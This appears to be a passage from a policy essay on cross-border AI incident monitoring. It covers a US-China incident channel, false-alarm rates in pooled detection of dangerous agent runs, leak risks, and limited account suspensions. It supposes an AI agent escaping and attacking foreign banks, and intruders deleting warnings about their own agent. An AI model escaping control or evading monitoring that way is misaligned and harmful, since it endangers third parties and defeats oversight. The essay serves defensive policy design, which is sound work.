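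The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from both governments, which also planned another round of talks for November. The quoted passages do not define an incident or specify how quickly either side should report one. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

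Such a channel could speed up attribution as well as data sharing. If an American company's agent escaped and attacked Chinese banks, Beijing might think the US government had attacked deliberately. American officials could explain that it was an accident and say which network addresses to block, but Chinese officials would have to answer the call and believe them. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. His refusal supports the case for getting the two governments into the habit of talking before they need to, which *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes.

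### False alarms, leaks and a single target

Evidence pooled from many companies could produce a very large number of false alarms. Suppose the pool covers 10 million agent runs a day, only one of which is dangerous, and the detector wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless runs. Staff would receive about 1,000 false alarms a day and at most one real one. If every alarm triggered a pause, the system would stop about 1,000 harmless runs each day.

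Pooling can also reduce false alarms if the system requires two independent records to agree. Suppose the developer's log and the victim's network log each wrongly flag one harmless run in 10,000. If their errors are unrelated, both would wrongly flag the same run only once in 100 million, or about once every ten days at 10 million runs a day. Two security firms that repeat the same mistaken warning therefore count as one source. The system would also have to wait for the second record, which in July took days to arrive.

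A leak could do serious harm because the pool might contain working jailbreaks, unfixed security flaws at hospitals, and details of unreleased models. According to AISI, Canada's AI Safety Institute argues for as much openness as possible about tests but would withhold sensitive details such as jailbreaks. Someone deciding on a pause might need those details.

A central pool would also attract attackers. In January 2024, intruders got into a CISA system that held chemical plants' security plans. CISA found no evidence of data theft but warned the companies that it was possible. If a pool were connected to automatic pauses, an intruder could also forge an alarm to shut down a hospital's AI service, or delete a warning about their own agent.

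Companies could avoid some of these dangers by keeping their records in-house and answering specific questions about them. The Chilean team could send the two network addresses to every participating company, and each company's software would search its own records and reply only if it found a match. A company could still search carelessly or hide a match that embarrassed it. An auditor could check for this by occasionally planting a harmless trace in a company's records and seeing whether the company reported it.

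Countries could also keep control over the halt itself by agreeing that a confirmed match would suspend an account for only six hours unless an authority in the cloud company's own country extended the suspension. A warning from Chile could then stop the Japanese account during the holiday without giving Chile any lasting power over a Japanese company. A false alarm would still cut off the account's owner for six hours, which could be dangerous if the owner were a hospital.
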